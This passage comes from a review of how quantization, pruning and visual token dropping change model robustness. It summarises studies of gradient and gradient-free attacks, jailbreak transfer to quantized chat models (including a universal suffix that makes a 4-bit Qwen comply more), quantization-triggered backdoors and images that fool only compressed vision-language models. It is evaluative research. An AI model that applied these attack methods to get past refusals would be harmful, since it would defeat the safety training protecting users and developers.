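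| Network | Version | No attack | Strong Carlini-Wagner | Strong salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Dense | 88.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 8-bit | 88.3 | 87.9 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Dense | 90.0 | 0.0 | 42.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 8-bit | 87.2 | 87.5 | 58.0 |
| ResNet-152 | Dense | 90.8 | 0.4 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 8-bit | 88.3 | 88.6 | 58.7 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack defeated the dense networks but barely affected the 8-bit ones. The percentages fit a test set of 281 images, which would mean that the 8-bit ResNet-18 classified one fewer image correctly under attack. Two of the 8-bit networks in the table were slightly more accurate under attack than without it. Elastic-net, a related gradient attack, was just as ineffective against them.

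The researchers attribute these results to gradient masking and note that an attacker could design attacks to overcome it. But they say they used only Carlini-Wagner, elastic-net and salt-and-pepper noise on the 8-bit networks because their quantization software has no backward pass. The first two attacks need gradients, and the paper doesn't explain where the gradients came from, so these two attacks may have had no useful gradients.

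The results differ for salt-and-pepper noise, the only one of the three attacks that needs no gradient. Its strong form left three of the five 8-bit networks less accurate than their dense originals. The researchers nevertheless recommend post-training quantization for its robustness. That advice may be sound for ordinary changes in lighting or image quality, which they also tested, but the gradient attacks don't support it. They could have checked the advice by running the images that fooled the dense networks on the 8-bit ones, but they report no transferred attacks.

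Parekh, Shukla and Shah (2022), in *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers*, found the opposite, that 8-bit networks were more vulnerable than the originals. PyTorch couldn't pass gradients through the 8-bit versions, so they used only three attacks that don't need gradients: rotating and shifting the image, adding salt-and-pepper noise, and blending in uniform noise.

Parekh and colleagues describe such attacks as less effective than gradient-based ones. Their results show how the 8-bit networks respond to crude changes, but don't give a good estimate of robust accuracy against a skilled attacker. The results also can't show whether quantization or pruning is safer, because the researchers attacked the pruned transformers with a different method, a gradient-based universal perturbation. A simulated 8-bit model would have let them use the gradient-based attack on both.

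A result that looks too good is another reason to check the attack. *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues, 2024) reports that one 8-bit network classified 84.93% of clothing images correctly both with and without an attack. The standard deviations across training runs were also identical. Other compressed networks fine-tuned on adversarial examples for the same task lost about 5 to 7 percentage points under attack. The result could come from a failed attack or a copying error, and the paper doesn't explain it.

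### Weak attacks on pruned networks

Pruning leaves the gradient intact, so it avoids the problems caused by rounding, but a direct attack on a pruned network can still be too weak. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 26 methods for pruning a network while preserving its robustness. Only ten had been tested with AutoAttack, according to the paper's table (the text says nine). A few of the methods were older than AutoAttack, and most of the others were tested mainly with PGD. In three cases, PGD ran for fewer than ten steps.

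Piras and colleagues pruned networks with the methods whose code they could run and tested them all with AutoAttack, using a budget of 8/255. This table compares some of their CIFAR-10 results with the PGD results in the original papers:

| Method | Network | Weights pruned | Original accuracy under PGD | New accuracy under AutoAttack | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinRep | ResNet18 | 90% | 49.30% | 42.93% | 6.37 |
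| RobustBird | ResNet18 | 90% | 49.09% | 43.35% | 5.74 |
| RobustBird | VGG16 | 90% | 47.09% | 41.62% | 5.47 |
| FlyingBird | ResNet18 | 90% | 50.97% | 46.49% | 4.48 |
| FlyingBird | ResNet18 | 95% | 49.62% | 46.10% | 3.52 |

In all the comparisons, the new figures were 1.70 to 6.37 points lower. The stronger attack probably explains much of the difference, but not necessarily all of it, because Piras and colleagues pruned the networks again instead of testing the original ones. For one method, RADMM, they also had to compare networks with different shares of weights removed.

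The choice of attack can also change which method looks best. On ResNet18 with 90% of the weights pruned, TwinRep was slightly ahead of RobustBird in the original figures and slightly behind it in the new ones. The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. Among three leading methods, HARP was the most robust against small perturbations, FlyingBird against those around 8/255, and HYDRA against larger ones.

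Piras and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on several of the dense networks, which allows a fairer comparison than the transfer test. HARP's dense ResNet18 was 81.30% accurate on clean images and 49.48% under attack. With 90% of its weights pruned, its clean accuracy was higher, at 83.38%, but its accuracy under attack was lower, at 45.40%.

### Running the attacks in both directions

A developer can guard against both poor transfer and a broken direct attack by computing adversarial examples on each model and testing both models on both sets. The two attacks should use the same images and perturbation budget and be equally thorough.

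The best estimate of each model's robust accuracy counts an input as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under both attacks. The same rule applies to the dense model, so the comparison no longer favours the compressed one.

The table uses invented accuracies, in percent, to show how to read some common patterns. "Dense to compressed" means the developer computed the attack on the dense model and ran it on the compressed one.

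| Dense direct | Dense to compressed | Compressed direct | Compressed to dense | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 42 | 40 | 42 | The models are about equally robust on average, and the transfer test gives nearly the right answer. |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 | The models are about equally robust on average but have different weaknesses. The transfer test overstates the compressed model's accuracy by 20 points. |
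| 40 | 42 | 25 | 55 | The compressed model is less robust, and the transfer test misses it. |
| 40 | 45 | 65 | 75 | The direct attack on the compressed model is broken, probably by gradient masking. The compressed model's robust accuracy is at most 45%. |
| 60 | 35 | 30 | 45 | The direct attack on the dense model is broken and needs fixing before the developer compares the models. |
| 40 | 65 | 65 | 70 | The compressed model may be more robust, or both attacks on it may be weak. The developer should try rescaled scores, more starts and gradient-free attacks. |

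The last pattern is the easiest to misread, because the direct and transferred attacks on the compressed model give similar results. Bernhard and colleagues' 1-bit network, for example, mostly resisted both a direct and a transferred gradient attack, but a direct attack that needed no gradient usually fooled it.

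## Do quantized language models have weaknesses that the original does not show?

Some quantized language models comply with harmful requests that their originals refuse. An attacker can search for text that widens this difference, though the search had only a modest effect in the experiment described below. Other 4-bit copies behave much like their originals or refuse more often, so a developer can't predict how a copy will behave from the number of bits alone.

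### How the transfer test works with prompts

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. Testers usually check a compressed model by running a fixed set of harmful or adversarial prompts on both it and the original, then comparing the results.

*LLMCBench* (2024), a benchmark for compressed language models, turns such a comparison into a score. It divides the compressed model's accuracy on adversarial and unusual text by the original's, and does the same for a test of truthfulness. If the average ratios are r and t, the score is

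√((r² + t²) / 2)

A score of 1 can mean that compression changed nothing or that a gain on one test offset a loss on the other. For example, ratios of 1.10 and 0.89 give a score of 1.00.

A fixed prompt set can have the same flaw as a transfer test, depending on where the prompts came from. Prompts that a person wrote without using either model are not tuned to either, though they may miss many of the models' weaknesses. But attack programs often rewrite a prompt until a particular model complies. If that model is the dense original, running the finished prompts on the compressed copy is a transfer test.

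In *HarmLevelBench*, Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) measured how much this matters for Vicuna 13B, a chat model with 13 billion weights. They quantized it with AWQ, which protects the weights that most affect the model's activations, then ran three automated attacks on 56 harmful questions. The table gives the percentage of attacks that humans judged successful.

| Attack | Original, direct | Quantized, transferred | Quantized, direct |
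|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.6 | 66.1 | 85.7 |
| B | 100.0 | 71.4 | 92.9 |
| C | 92.9 | 42.9 | 66.1 |

The direct attacks succeeded less often on the quantized model than on the original, so quantization may have made it somewhat harder to jailbreak. The transferred attacks overstated the quantized model's resistance by 20 to 23 percentage points.

The result depends on who judges the answers, though. When a language model judged them and counted only full compliance, attacks B and C succeeded more often when transferred than when direct. For transferred attack C, this judge rated 62.5% of the answers as fully compliant, while only 42.9% counted as successes of any kind under human judgement.

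### Which models did *Decoding Compressed Trust* attack?

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) ran an early and unusually broad test with fixed prompts. They compressed Llama 2 13B, its chat version and Vicuna 13B, and compared each with its original on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. They concluded that a 4-bit model keeps the trustworthiness of its original, while pruning half the weights seriously reduces it.

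One of the eight tests, AdvGLUE++, measures resistance to adversarial text, whose wording has been altered to make a model misjudge, for example, whether a sentence is positive or negative. According to Hong and colleagues, its creators made the texts by attacking open models such as Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. Some of the attacks may therefore have been made directly on the original Vicuna, but all of them were transferred to its compressed copies. None of the listed targets was a Llama 2 model or a compressed copy of one.

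The table shows how compression changed the score on this test, in points out of 100. GPTQ is a quantization method that adjusts the weights layer by layer to limit the error. The methods in the last three rows each prune half of the weights, but use different rules to choose which half.

| Compression | Llama 2 13B Chat | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, AWQ | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
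| 8-bit, GPTQ | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Pruned, magnitude | +9.0 | −2.6 | +7.4 |
| Pruned, SparseGPT | +3.1 | +3.2 | +13.6 |
| Pruned, Wanda | +2.4 | −1.8 | +16.5 |

The pruned Vicuna models gained 7 to 17 points on adversarial text but lost 15 to 22 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A likelier explanation for the gains than better comprehension is that the adversarial texts, some of them made for the original Vicuna, worked less well on models that pruning had changed. This can't be the whole explanation, because one pruned version of Llama 2 Chat gained 9 points even though it wasn't derived from any model listed as a target of the texts.

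The 8-bit models scored almost exactly the same as their originals, which suggests that they responded to these texts in much the same way. Hong and colleagues didn't attack any compressed model directly, so the scores don't show how the 8-bit models would respond to texts written to fool them.

Serious weaknesses appeared at 3 bits, even without a direct attack. A 3-bit GPTQ version of Llama 2 13B Chat lost only about 8 points on MMLU but about 50 on toxicity. It had largely stopped following instructions, including the instruction to avoid toxic content. The 3-bit AWQ version did not fail in this way. Even at 4 bits, GPTQ models made with different random samples of calibration text could differ by more than 5 points in fairness, ethics and resistance to misleading examples. Test results for one 4-bit copy may therefore be a poor guide to another.

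### A search for text that affects only the 4-bit model

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) deliberately looked for a weakness of the compressed model. They compared Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights, in its original 16-bit format (BF16) and with 4-bit weights (INT4). They wanted a single piece of text that would work with many different harmful requests.

Their search rewarded compliance by the INT4 model and discouraged it in the original, much as DIVA does with image classifiers. They got the gradients from simulated quantization but tested the finished text on the real INT4 model. The table shows the percentage of 426 harmful requests that each model complied with. None of these requests were used in the search.

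| Judge | Model | Without the added text | With the added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main judge | BF16 | 35.9 | 32.6 |
| Main judge | INT4 | 44.1 | 46.2 |
| Refusal phrases only | BF16 | 38.3 | 44.6 |
| Refusal phrases only | INT4 | 46.2 | 80.0 |

The main judge was a language model trained to decide whether an answer essentially fulfils the request. With this judge, the gap between the two models' compliance rates grew from 8.2 to 13.6 percentage points, or from 35 requests to 58. Most of the increase came from the original model, which complied with 14 fewer requests than before, while the INT4 model complied with nine more.

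The text did affect the models differently. In a sample of 64 requests, the number of INT4 answers that began with "Sure" rose from 2 to 37, while the number of BF16 answers that began with a refusal rose from 14 to 33. Chance is unlikely to explain such large changes in opposite directions. But the search rewarded only an agreeable opening, and an answer that opens that way may still be harmless.

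The second judge in the table checked for typical refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as compliance. By this measure, the gap grew to 35.5 points. The INT4 model gave 341 answers without a refusal phrase, but the main judge found that it had fulfilled only 197 requests. The phrase check therefore counted as compliant at least 144 answers that did not give the user what they had asked for.

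The effect is much smaller than DIVA's on undefended image classifiers. This may be partly because DIVA calculates a new perturbation for each image, while Agnihotri and colleagues used the same text for every request. The text also worked less well on new requests than on the requests used in the search, where the gap grew from −4 to +25 points.

The study didn't test an ordinary direct attack on the INT4 model, so we can't tell how much the second half of the objective helped. It also didn't search for text that jailbreaks only the original model. If such text were equally easy to find, the results would show that the models have different weaknesses, not that the INT4 model has more. The study tested only Qwen3 models and gives no confidence intervals.

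### Incoherent answers can look like compliance

Agnihotri and colleagues also ran ordinary benchmarks of 300 prompts each on Qwen3-4B. The INT4 model followed instructions almost as well as the original (82.3% success against 83.3%), but it complied with requests to deceive 53.7% of the time, up from 42.7%. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the original complied with 14.7%, the INT4 model with 19.0%, and an AWQ version with only 11.0%, so 4-bit quantization didn't always weaken refusals even in this one model.

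A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, seemed to change much more. Its compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 56.7% to 77.6% with INT4 quantization. However, the researchers classed 42% of the INT4 model's answers as incoherent because they were so repetitive, compared with 3% of the original's. Some of the apparent compliance may have occurred because the model could no longer write a proper refusal. Testers who measure how much harmful help a model gives therefore have to check whether its answers make sense.

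### Models that keep their quality but lose their refusals

A developer might skip safety tests on a quantized model if its general quality has hardly changed. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this shortcut on 51 pairs of model and quantization format. The pairs covered six models of up to about 7 billion weights and included the high-precision baselines.

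He looked for versions whose quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline, or improved, while their refusal of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Nine of the 51 pairs met this definition, and seven of those used AWQ or GPTQ. One more came close. These are some of the nine, with changes in percentage points:

| Model | Quantization | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
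| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

No attacker had to change the requests for this to happen. A developer who relied on the quality score would probably have approved all these models.

The quality score, BERTScore, measures how closely an answer matches a reference text. We wouldn't expect rounding to improve a model by 8 points, so the score may be missing damage that a better quality test would find. If so, the shortcut would be less dangerous for developers with better tests, but it would also confirm that this score can't replace a safety test.

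Refusal rates changed much more in some formats than in others. The GGUF format has a version called Q2_K, which stores most weights with very few bits, and a more common one called Q4_K_M. As scored by the study's main judge, a language model, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points with Q4_K_M, but rates changed by up to 57 points with AWQ and 51 with GPTQ.

Kadadekar used a second language model to judge 11,470 answers again. Its labels matched the main judge's on 89.9% of them, and all ten problem cases kept their classification. Searching for refusal phrases was much less reliable, differing from the main judge by 65 percentage points for one quantized Mistral 7B. No people checked the labels, so the two language models could be making the same mistakes.

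Models that had lost refusals also tended to word their remaining refusals less consistently. A score based on this drift, meant as a quick warning sign, flagged all ten problem cases. But Kadadekar set the score's weights and cutoff using the same models, so it may do worse on others.

### Is quantization different from random noise?

Quantization changes a model's weights slightly, and any change of that size might disturb its refusals. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested this on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights, setting out the main tests in advance.

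Two of the 4-bit models differed from their originals, in opposite directions. When the researcher supplied the beginning of a compliant answer, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful content for 24.2% of requests and the original for 18.0%. On a separate set of jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% and the original with 45.0%.

The Llama model also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not simply become safer. This comparison was not among the planned tests.

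To separate the effect of quantization from that of noise, Kaya made other versions of the model with weight changes of the same size. In one, Kaya reversed the rounding errors. For example, if rounding turns a weight of 0.234 into 0.2, the error is −0.034, and reversing it gives 0.268. In others, Kaya shuffled the errors among nearby weights or replaced them with random noise. The table shows how each version changed harmful compliance, in percentage points.

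| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, answer begun for it | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit quantization | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the rounding error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the rounding error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Reversed rounding error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The direction of the change seems to depend on the particular pattern of rounding errors. Quantization moved the models, and larger rounding errors produced larger changes, but random disturbances of the same size barely moved them on average. Individual random versions of Llama still ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and six versions are too few to show the full range of what noise can do.

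This helps explain why studies of quantized models disagree. Kadadekar found that GPTQ quantization lowered Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate by 21 points, while Kaya found that a GPTQ version complied with jailbreaks 5.2 points less often. Different prompts and judges may explain some of the disagreement, but the two studies also used different quantization software, which can produce different rounding errors from the same method. Attackers can also exploit rounding errors deliberately, as with the backdoors mentioned earlier that become active only after quantization.

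Checking how well the model predicts text might not reveal the change either. Half the rounding error hardly affected Llama's predictions of ordinary answers but already lowered its compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points.

The size of the change in Qwen2.5-3B is uncertain. Kaya labelled a sample of the answers by hand, without knowing which model had written them, and estimated an increase of 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4) instead of 6.2. The automatic judge often missed answers that had begun to comply when the length limit cut them off.

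### Two answers can differ by chance

Counting compressed-only failures is harder with language models than with image classifiers, because small changes can lead to a different answer. When Kaya wrote the start of the answer, the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful content exactly as often as the original. Yet the judge labelled the two models' answers differently on 104 of 562 requests, and each model was the only one to give harmful content on 52.

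That looks like the disagreement that equal accuracies can conceal in image classifiers, but most of the 52 apparent compressed-only failures may reflect unstable answers rather than a weakness that quantization added. Chat models often choose their words partly at random, and two runs of the original Llama with this randomness turned on disagreed on 18.9% of the requests. A run of the original and a run of the 4-bit model disagreed on 19.4%, almost the same share.

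Even 8-bit versions changed the label on 3% to 10% of requests without significantly changing the overall rate. A tester who finds a prompt that seems to jailbreak only the compressed model should run it several times on both models, with random sampling turned on, before concluding that the original does not share the weakness.

### Can the original's evaluation count for a quantized copy under the EU code?

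The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows a company to do less for a model that resembles one it has already assessed. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), allows the assessed model to serve as a "safe reference model". If the company can justify treating another model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk, it doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access to that model to study the risk after release. If it can justify this for every risk it has identified, it can also skip the usual six-monthly update of its safety report.

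These rules reduce the company's duties, but it still has to look for new risks in the derived model and explain in its report why the models are similar enough. The chapter's examples of model versions include fine-tuned ones and ones with different safeguards, but not quantized ones. A widely used quantized version would probably still count, because risk assessment generally covers all versions that contribute to a model's risk, including those in wide use.

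An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that a similarly safe model can also be exempt from independent evaluation, and that companies judge similarity partly by benchmark performance. Judging a quantized model this way would be sound only if the benchmarks directly measured the relevant risks, because Kadadekar's results show that general quality scores can stay the same while refusals drop sharply.

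Many quantized models also fall outside the code. The European Commission describes the safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, but third parties often make the 4-bit copies that people run on their own laptops and phones.

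## Do vision-language models that discard image tokens have the same problem?

Vision-language models that discard image tokens have the same problem. An attacker can change an image so that the model answers correctly when it keeps all the image tokens but wrongly when it discards some to save computation. In *Still There, No Longer Seen*, an attack designed to do this fooled the compressed model but not the full one on about 20% of questions, compared with about 5% for an attack designed for the full model.

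### How the models choose what to discard

A vision-language model first runs an image through a vision encoder, which divides it into small patches and turns each patch into a token. A token is a list of numbers that the language model processes along with the user's question about the image. LLaVA, a widely studied open model, uses 576 tokens per image. The language model compares every token with every other, so the computation this step requires grows with the square of the number of tokens. Image tokens often make up about 80% of the input, according to *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks*.

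Visual token compression reduces computation by passing on fewer image tokens, usually without retraining the model. The number of tokens kept is called the token budget. *A Comprehensive Study on Visual Token Redundancy* (2025) sorts the methods into four groups: those that shrink the grid of tokens, for example by averaging neighbours; those that remove or merge similar tokens; those that rank tokens by attention (a score for how strongly one token influences another); and those that use the question to decide which tokens to keep.

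VisionZip keeps the image tokens that receive the most attention in the vision encoder and merges the rest into a few extra tokens. FastV ranks tokens inside the language model and drops the lowest-ranked ones after the second layer. In both cases, the model with all its tokens corresponds to the dense original, and the same model with fewer tokens corresponds to the compressed model.

### Why a small change can remove the evidence

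Suppose a system has four image tokens with attention scores of 0.30, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.19, and keeps the two with the highest scores. The second token shows a traffic light. If an attacker lowers its score to 0.25 and raises the third token's to 0.26, the traffic light disappears from the compressed input. The full-token model still has all four tokens, with slightly different scores.

Random noise can sometimes do this too. In *Less Is More*, noise lowered LLaVA's accuracy on POPE, which asks whether an object is in a picture, by 2.3 percentage points with all tokens and by 9.3 when FastV kept a fifth of them. In a related test, the researchers added noise but made the system keep the tokens it had chosen for the clean image, and accuracy returned almost to its clean level. But on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, noise hurt the compressed model less, lowering LLaVA's accuracy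 by 13.4 points with all tokens and by 11.0 with a fifth.

*Still There, No Longer Seen* tests the effect of token choice on images that fooled LLaVA only when it was compressed. The researchers replaced 7.5% of the tokens that VisionZip had kept individually with ones it had dropped, leaving the image and the token budget unchanged. Random swaps corrected 17.4% of the failures, while swaps chosen with knowledge of the right answer corrected 42.0%. The choice of tokens therefore matters, but more than half of the failures remained even with the informed swaps.

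### Where the comparison with compressed weights breaks down

Dropping tokens doesn't change the model's weights, so a tester can recover the original model exactly by turning compression off. Any difference between the answers with and without compression comes from the compression step. With pruned or quantized networks, retraining may also contribute to the difference.

The attacker can also influence which information the model loses, because a token compressor makes a new selection for every image. By contrast, a developer prunes or rounds the weights once, before the attacker chooses an image. Rounded activations also depend on the input, but rounding usually changes a value only slightly, while dropping a token can remove a whole image patch.

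Some systems lower the token budget when they are busy, so there may also be no single compressed model to test. The same image could get a right answer at one moment and a wrong one later, and an operator who reruns it with all the tokens may be unable to reproduce the mistake.

Token selection, like quantization, has no useful gradient because each token is either kept or dropped. The attacks below avoid this problem by changing the attention scores or the tokens' contents, which do have gradients.

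### Do attacks on all the tokens overstate robustness?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* by varying how many tokens an existing attack, VEAttack, tried to distort. VEAttack needs only the vision encoder. It changes the image to make the encoder's output as different as possible from its output for the original image. The table gives LLaVA's accuracy in percent after compression with VisionZip.

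| Tokens attacked | Model keeps 192 | Model keeps 64 | Model keeps 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 576 | 55.7 | 53.5 | 49.7 |
| Top 192 | 50.7 | 48.8 | 45.3 |
| Top 64 | 53.2 | 48.7 | 44.7 |
| Top 16 | 60.4 | 56.0 | 44.4 |

The attack on all 576 tokens overstated the compressed model's accuracy by about five points at every token budget. Part of its effect was on tokens that the model later discarded. But concentrating the attack on too few tokens was less effective than attacking them all, which is a problem for an attacker who doesn't know the budget.

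Zhang and colleagues designed their own attack, CAGE, for an attacker who has the vision encoder but not the language model, the compression method or the token budget. They treat every budget from 16 to 192 tokens as equally likely and weight each token's distortion by its chance of surviving compression. The top 16 tokens get full weight, a token ranked about 100th gets roughly half, and those below 192nd get none. They also try to raise the attention scores of the most distorted tokens so that the compressor keeps them.

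They tested CAGE on LLaVA with five compression methods and a perturbation budget of 2/255. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

| Tokens kept | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, VEAttack | TextVQA, CAGE | VQA-v2, clean | VQA-v2, VEAttack | VQA-v2, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 (all) | 57.5 | 34.7 | 26.5 | 74.5 | 55.8 | 49.4 |
| 192 | 56.7 | 33.5 | 23.4 | 73.4 | 55.4 | 47.2 |
| 64 | 53.4 | 31.1 | 18.9 | 69.8 | 54.0 | 45.0 |
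| 16 | 40.1 | 25.5 | 15.7 | 61.6 | 50.3 | 42.9 |

With 64 tokens, VEAttack overstated accuracy compared with CAGE by 12.2 points on TextVQA and 9.0 on VQA-v2, a set of general questions about photographs. Most of this gap was already present in the uncompressed model, where CAGE lowered accuracy by 8.2 and 6.4 points more than VEAttack did. Compression widened the gap by about 4 points on TextVQA and 2.6 on VQA-v2.

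A developer who tests only with VEAttack, the weaker attack, could still wrongly conclude that compression makes a model slightly more robust. On TextVQA, LLaVA kept 60% of its clean accuracy under VEAttack with all its image tokens and 64% with 16. Under CAGE, it kept 46% with all its tokens and 39% with 16.

CAGE had a smaller advantage on Qwen2.5-VL. With a quarter of the tokens kept, average accuracy on TextVQA was 22.5% under VEAttack and 18.2% under CAGE. On GQA, which tests reasoning about objects and their relations, the figures were 34.4% and 33.2%. Zhang and colleagues point out that Qwen's encoder already merges tokens, so even the ordinary attack operates on a partly compressed image.

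*Less Is More* reports mixed results. An ordinary attack made on the full-token LLaVA reduced its accuracy on POPE to 12.1%, and reduced the accuracy of the version with a fifth of its tokens to 12.7%. The paper's own Compression-Aware Attack (CAA) did less damage, leaving the compressed version 36.3% accurate. On Qwen2.5-VL, CAA did more damage, with accuracy at 6.1% compared with 16.6% under the ordinary attack. The ordinary attack was stronger on five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark tested with FastV. On LLaVA, however, it revealed few failures that occurred only in the compressed version, because the full-token model was nearly always wrong too.

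### Images that fool only the compressed version

CAA searches for compressed-only failures. Its attacker knows the model, the question and the compression settings. The attack changes only the parts of the image that the model ranks lowest, pushes them up the ranking and removes any useful content from them. The full-token model still has the important parts. These are the accuracies on POPE, in percent, with FastV and a perturbation budget of 32/255:

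| Tokens kept | LLaVA compressed, clean | LLaVA full, attacked | LLaVA compressed, attacked | Qwen compressed, clean | Qwen full, attacked | Qwen compressed, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.2 | 90.0 | 60.5 | 93.3 | 81.7 | 37.9 |
| 30% | 91.6 | 92.3 | 47.6 | 90.0 | 87.5 | 22.2 |
| 20% | 88.4 | 92.0 | 36.3 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 6.1 |
| 10% | 74.0 | 96.5 | 15.9 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 10.8 |

When LLaVA kept a fifth of its image tokens, at least 55% of the attacked images fooled the compressed model but not the original. The damage generally grew as the models kept fewer tokens.

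These accuracies are surprisingly low for yes-or-no questions, since guessing should give about 50%. Perhaps most of the questions were about objects that were present, and the model answered "no" when it no longer detected them. If so, the attack would succeed less often on a balanced set of questions.

The researchers also built a version of the attack for someone who has neither the target model nor its compression settings. It adds a border to the image and makes the border's tokens rank above the picture's. On average, the damage was still about 30 percentage points greater with compression than without. But the border covers about 30% of the patches and can contain any pixel values, so it is much more visible than an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

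*Still There, No Longer Seen* gives stronger evidence for small perturbations. Its attack, CIRA, needs only the vision encoder and uses a perturbation budget of 4/255. It is designed to reverse the ranking of the tokens while preserving the contents of the important tokens it ranks lower. The researchers tested one altered version of each image with four compression methods and four token budgets. They counted compressed-only failures among questions that both versions of LLaVA had answered correctly before the attack. The table gives average percentages over three benchmarks.

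| Attack | Fooled the full-token model | Fooled only the compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| VEAttack | 46.0 | 5.5 |
| CAGE | 50.2 | 5.9 |
| CAA | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| CIRA | 6.9 | 20.4 |

VEAttack and CAGE produced few failures that occurred only in the compressed model, because they often fooled the original model too. CAA rarely fooled either model. It did little better with FastV, the compression method used in CAA's main experiments, so its success there probably depended on a perturbation budget eight times larger.

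CIRA also succeeded more often when the developer compressed more heavily. With VisionZip and 192 tokens, LLaVA was 84.3% accurate on clean POPE images, against 84.6% with all its tokens, and CIRA caused compressed-only failures on 7.6% of the questions. With 32 tokens, clean accuracy fell to 73.0% and compressed-only failures rose to 27.0% of the questions. A developer who compresses lightly therefore faces a smaller risk than the 20% average.

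The highest rates of compressed-only failures came from models that had lost much of their accuracy to compression. On TextVQA, CIRA caused these failures on 49.7% of eligible questions for Qwen3-VL with VisionZip. But compression alone had reduced that model's accuracy from 88.6% to 40.6%, so few developers would use it to read text. On the other two benchmarks, CAGE sometimes found more compressed-only failures in the newer models than CIRA did.

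### How many failures does the attack cause?

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, pursued the same goal with a perturbation budget of 2/255. Their attack, FATA, also needs only the vision encoder when used on LLaVA. It lowers the attention scores of the 64 highest-ranked tokens while keeping their contents close to the original.

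The token budget for each combination of dataset and compression method was the smallest that kept at least 80% of LLaVA's clean accuracy. The last column below covers only questions that both the full-token and compressed versions answered correctly before the attack, and that the full-token version still answered correctly under attack.

| Attack | Full-token accuracy kept | Compressed model wrong |
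|---|---|---|
| FATA | 96.3% | 22.1% |
| FATA, lowering attention only | 66.7% | 32.9% |
| FATA, preserving contents only | 98.5% | 14.5% |
| CAA | 89.8% | 15.7% |
| CAGE | 36.6% | 43.1% |

CAGE's 43.1% is less impressive than it looks, because it applies only to the minority of questions that the full-token model still got right.

The version of FATA that only preserves the tokens' contents, without trying to change which tokens survive, still produced a failure rate of 14.5%, compared with 22.1% for the full attack. Much of FATA's failure rate may therefore come from answers that almost any small change could alter, as with the unstable answers of quantized language models. The same kind of control for CIRA, tested with VisionZip, produced a failure rate of 3.7%, compared with 18.2% for the full attack, so changing the ranking seems to cause most of CIRA's failures.

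Two features of the FATA experiment may also have affected the rates. Yan and colleagues used only questions that LLaVA got wrong when they replaced the picture with a black image, so the answers depended heavily on visual evidence. They also filled the empty positions with copies of the surviving tokens, so the language model still received a full-length input. A deployed system would normally pass on the shorter input to save computation.

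Adapted versions of FATA produced higher failure rates on newer models, with 46.4% on Qwen3.5-9B and 40.4% on InternVL3.5-8B. The Qwen model kept 99.3% of its full-token accuracy under attack. But the token budgets were tighter for these models' needs. Compression alone left them with about 73% of their clean accuracy on average, below the 80% that Yan and colleagues had required for LLaVA.

### Discarding tokens can also make a model safer

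Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, found that removing certain image tokens made models refuse more harmful requests. They suspected that tokens poorly aligned with the text interfere with the language model's safety training, so they removed the image tokens with the weakest attention links to the later part of the prompt. On three collections of harmful prompts and images, Qwen2.5-VL's average refusal rate rose from 20.4% to 33.7%.

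Other compression methods gave mixed results. FastV raised Qwen's refusal rate from 8.5% to 29.8% on one collection but lowered it from 19.0% to zero on another. The choice of tokens mattered here too, because removing the best-aligned ones sharply reduced refusals.

These results don't contradict the attacks that cause wrong answers. Gu and colleagues measured refusals on existing collections and chose the layer and the share of tokens to remove by testing many settings on separate examples. An attacker who knew the selection rule could try to make the model discard the tokens that help it recognise a harmful request.

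### How well do the defences work?

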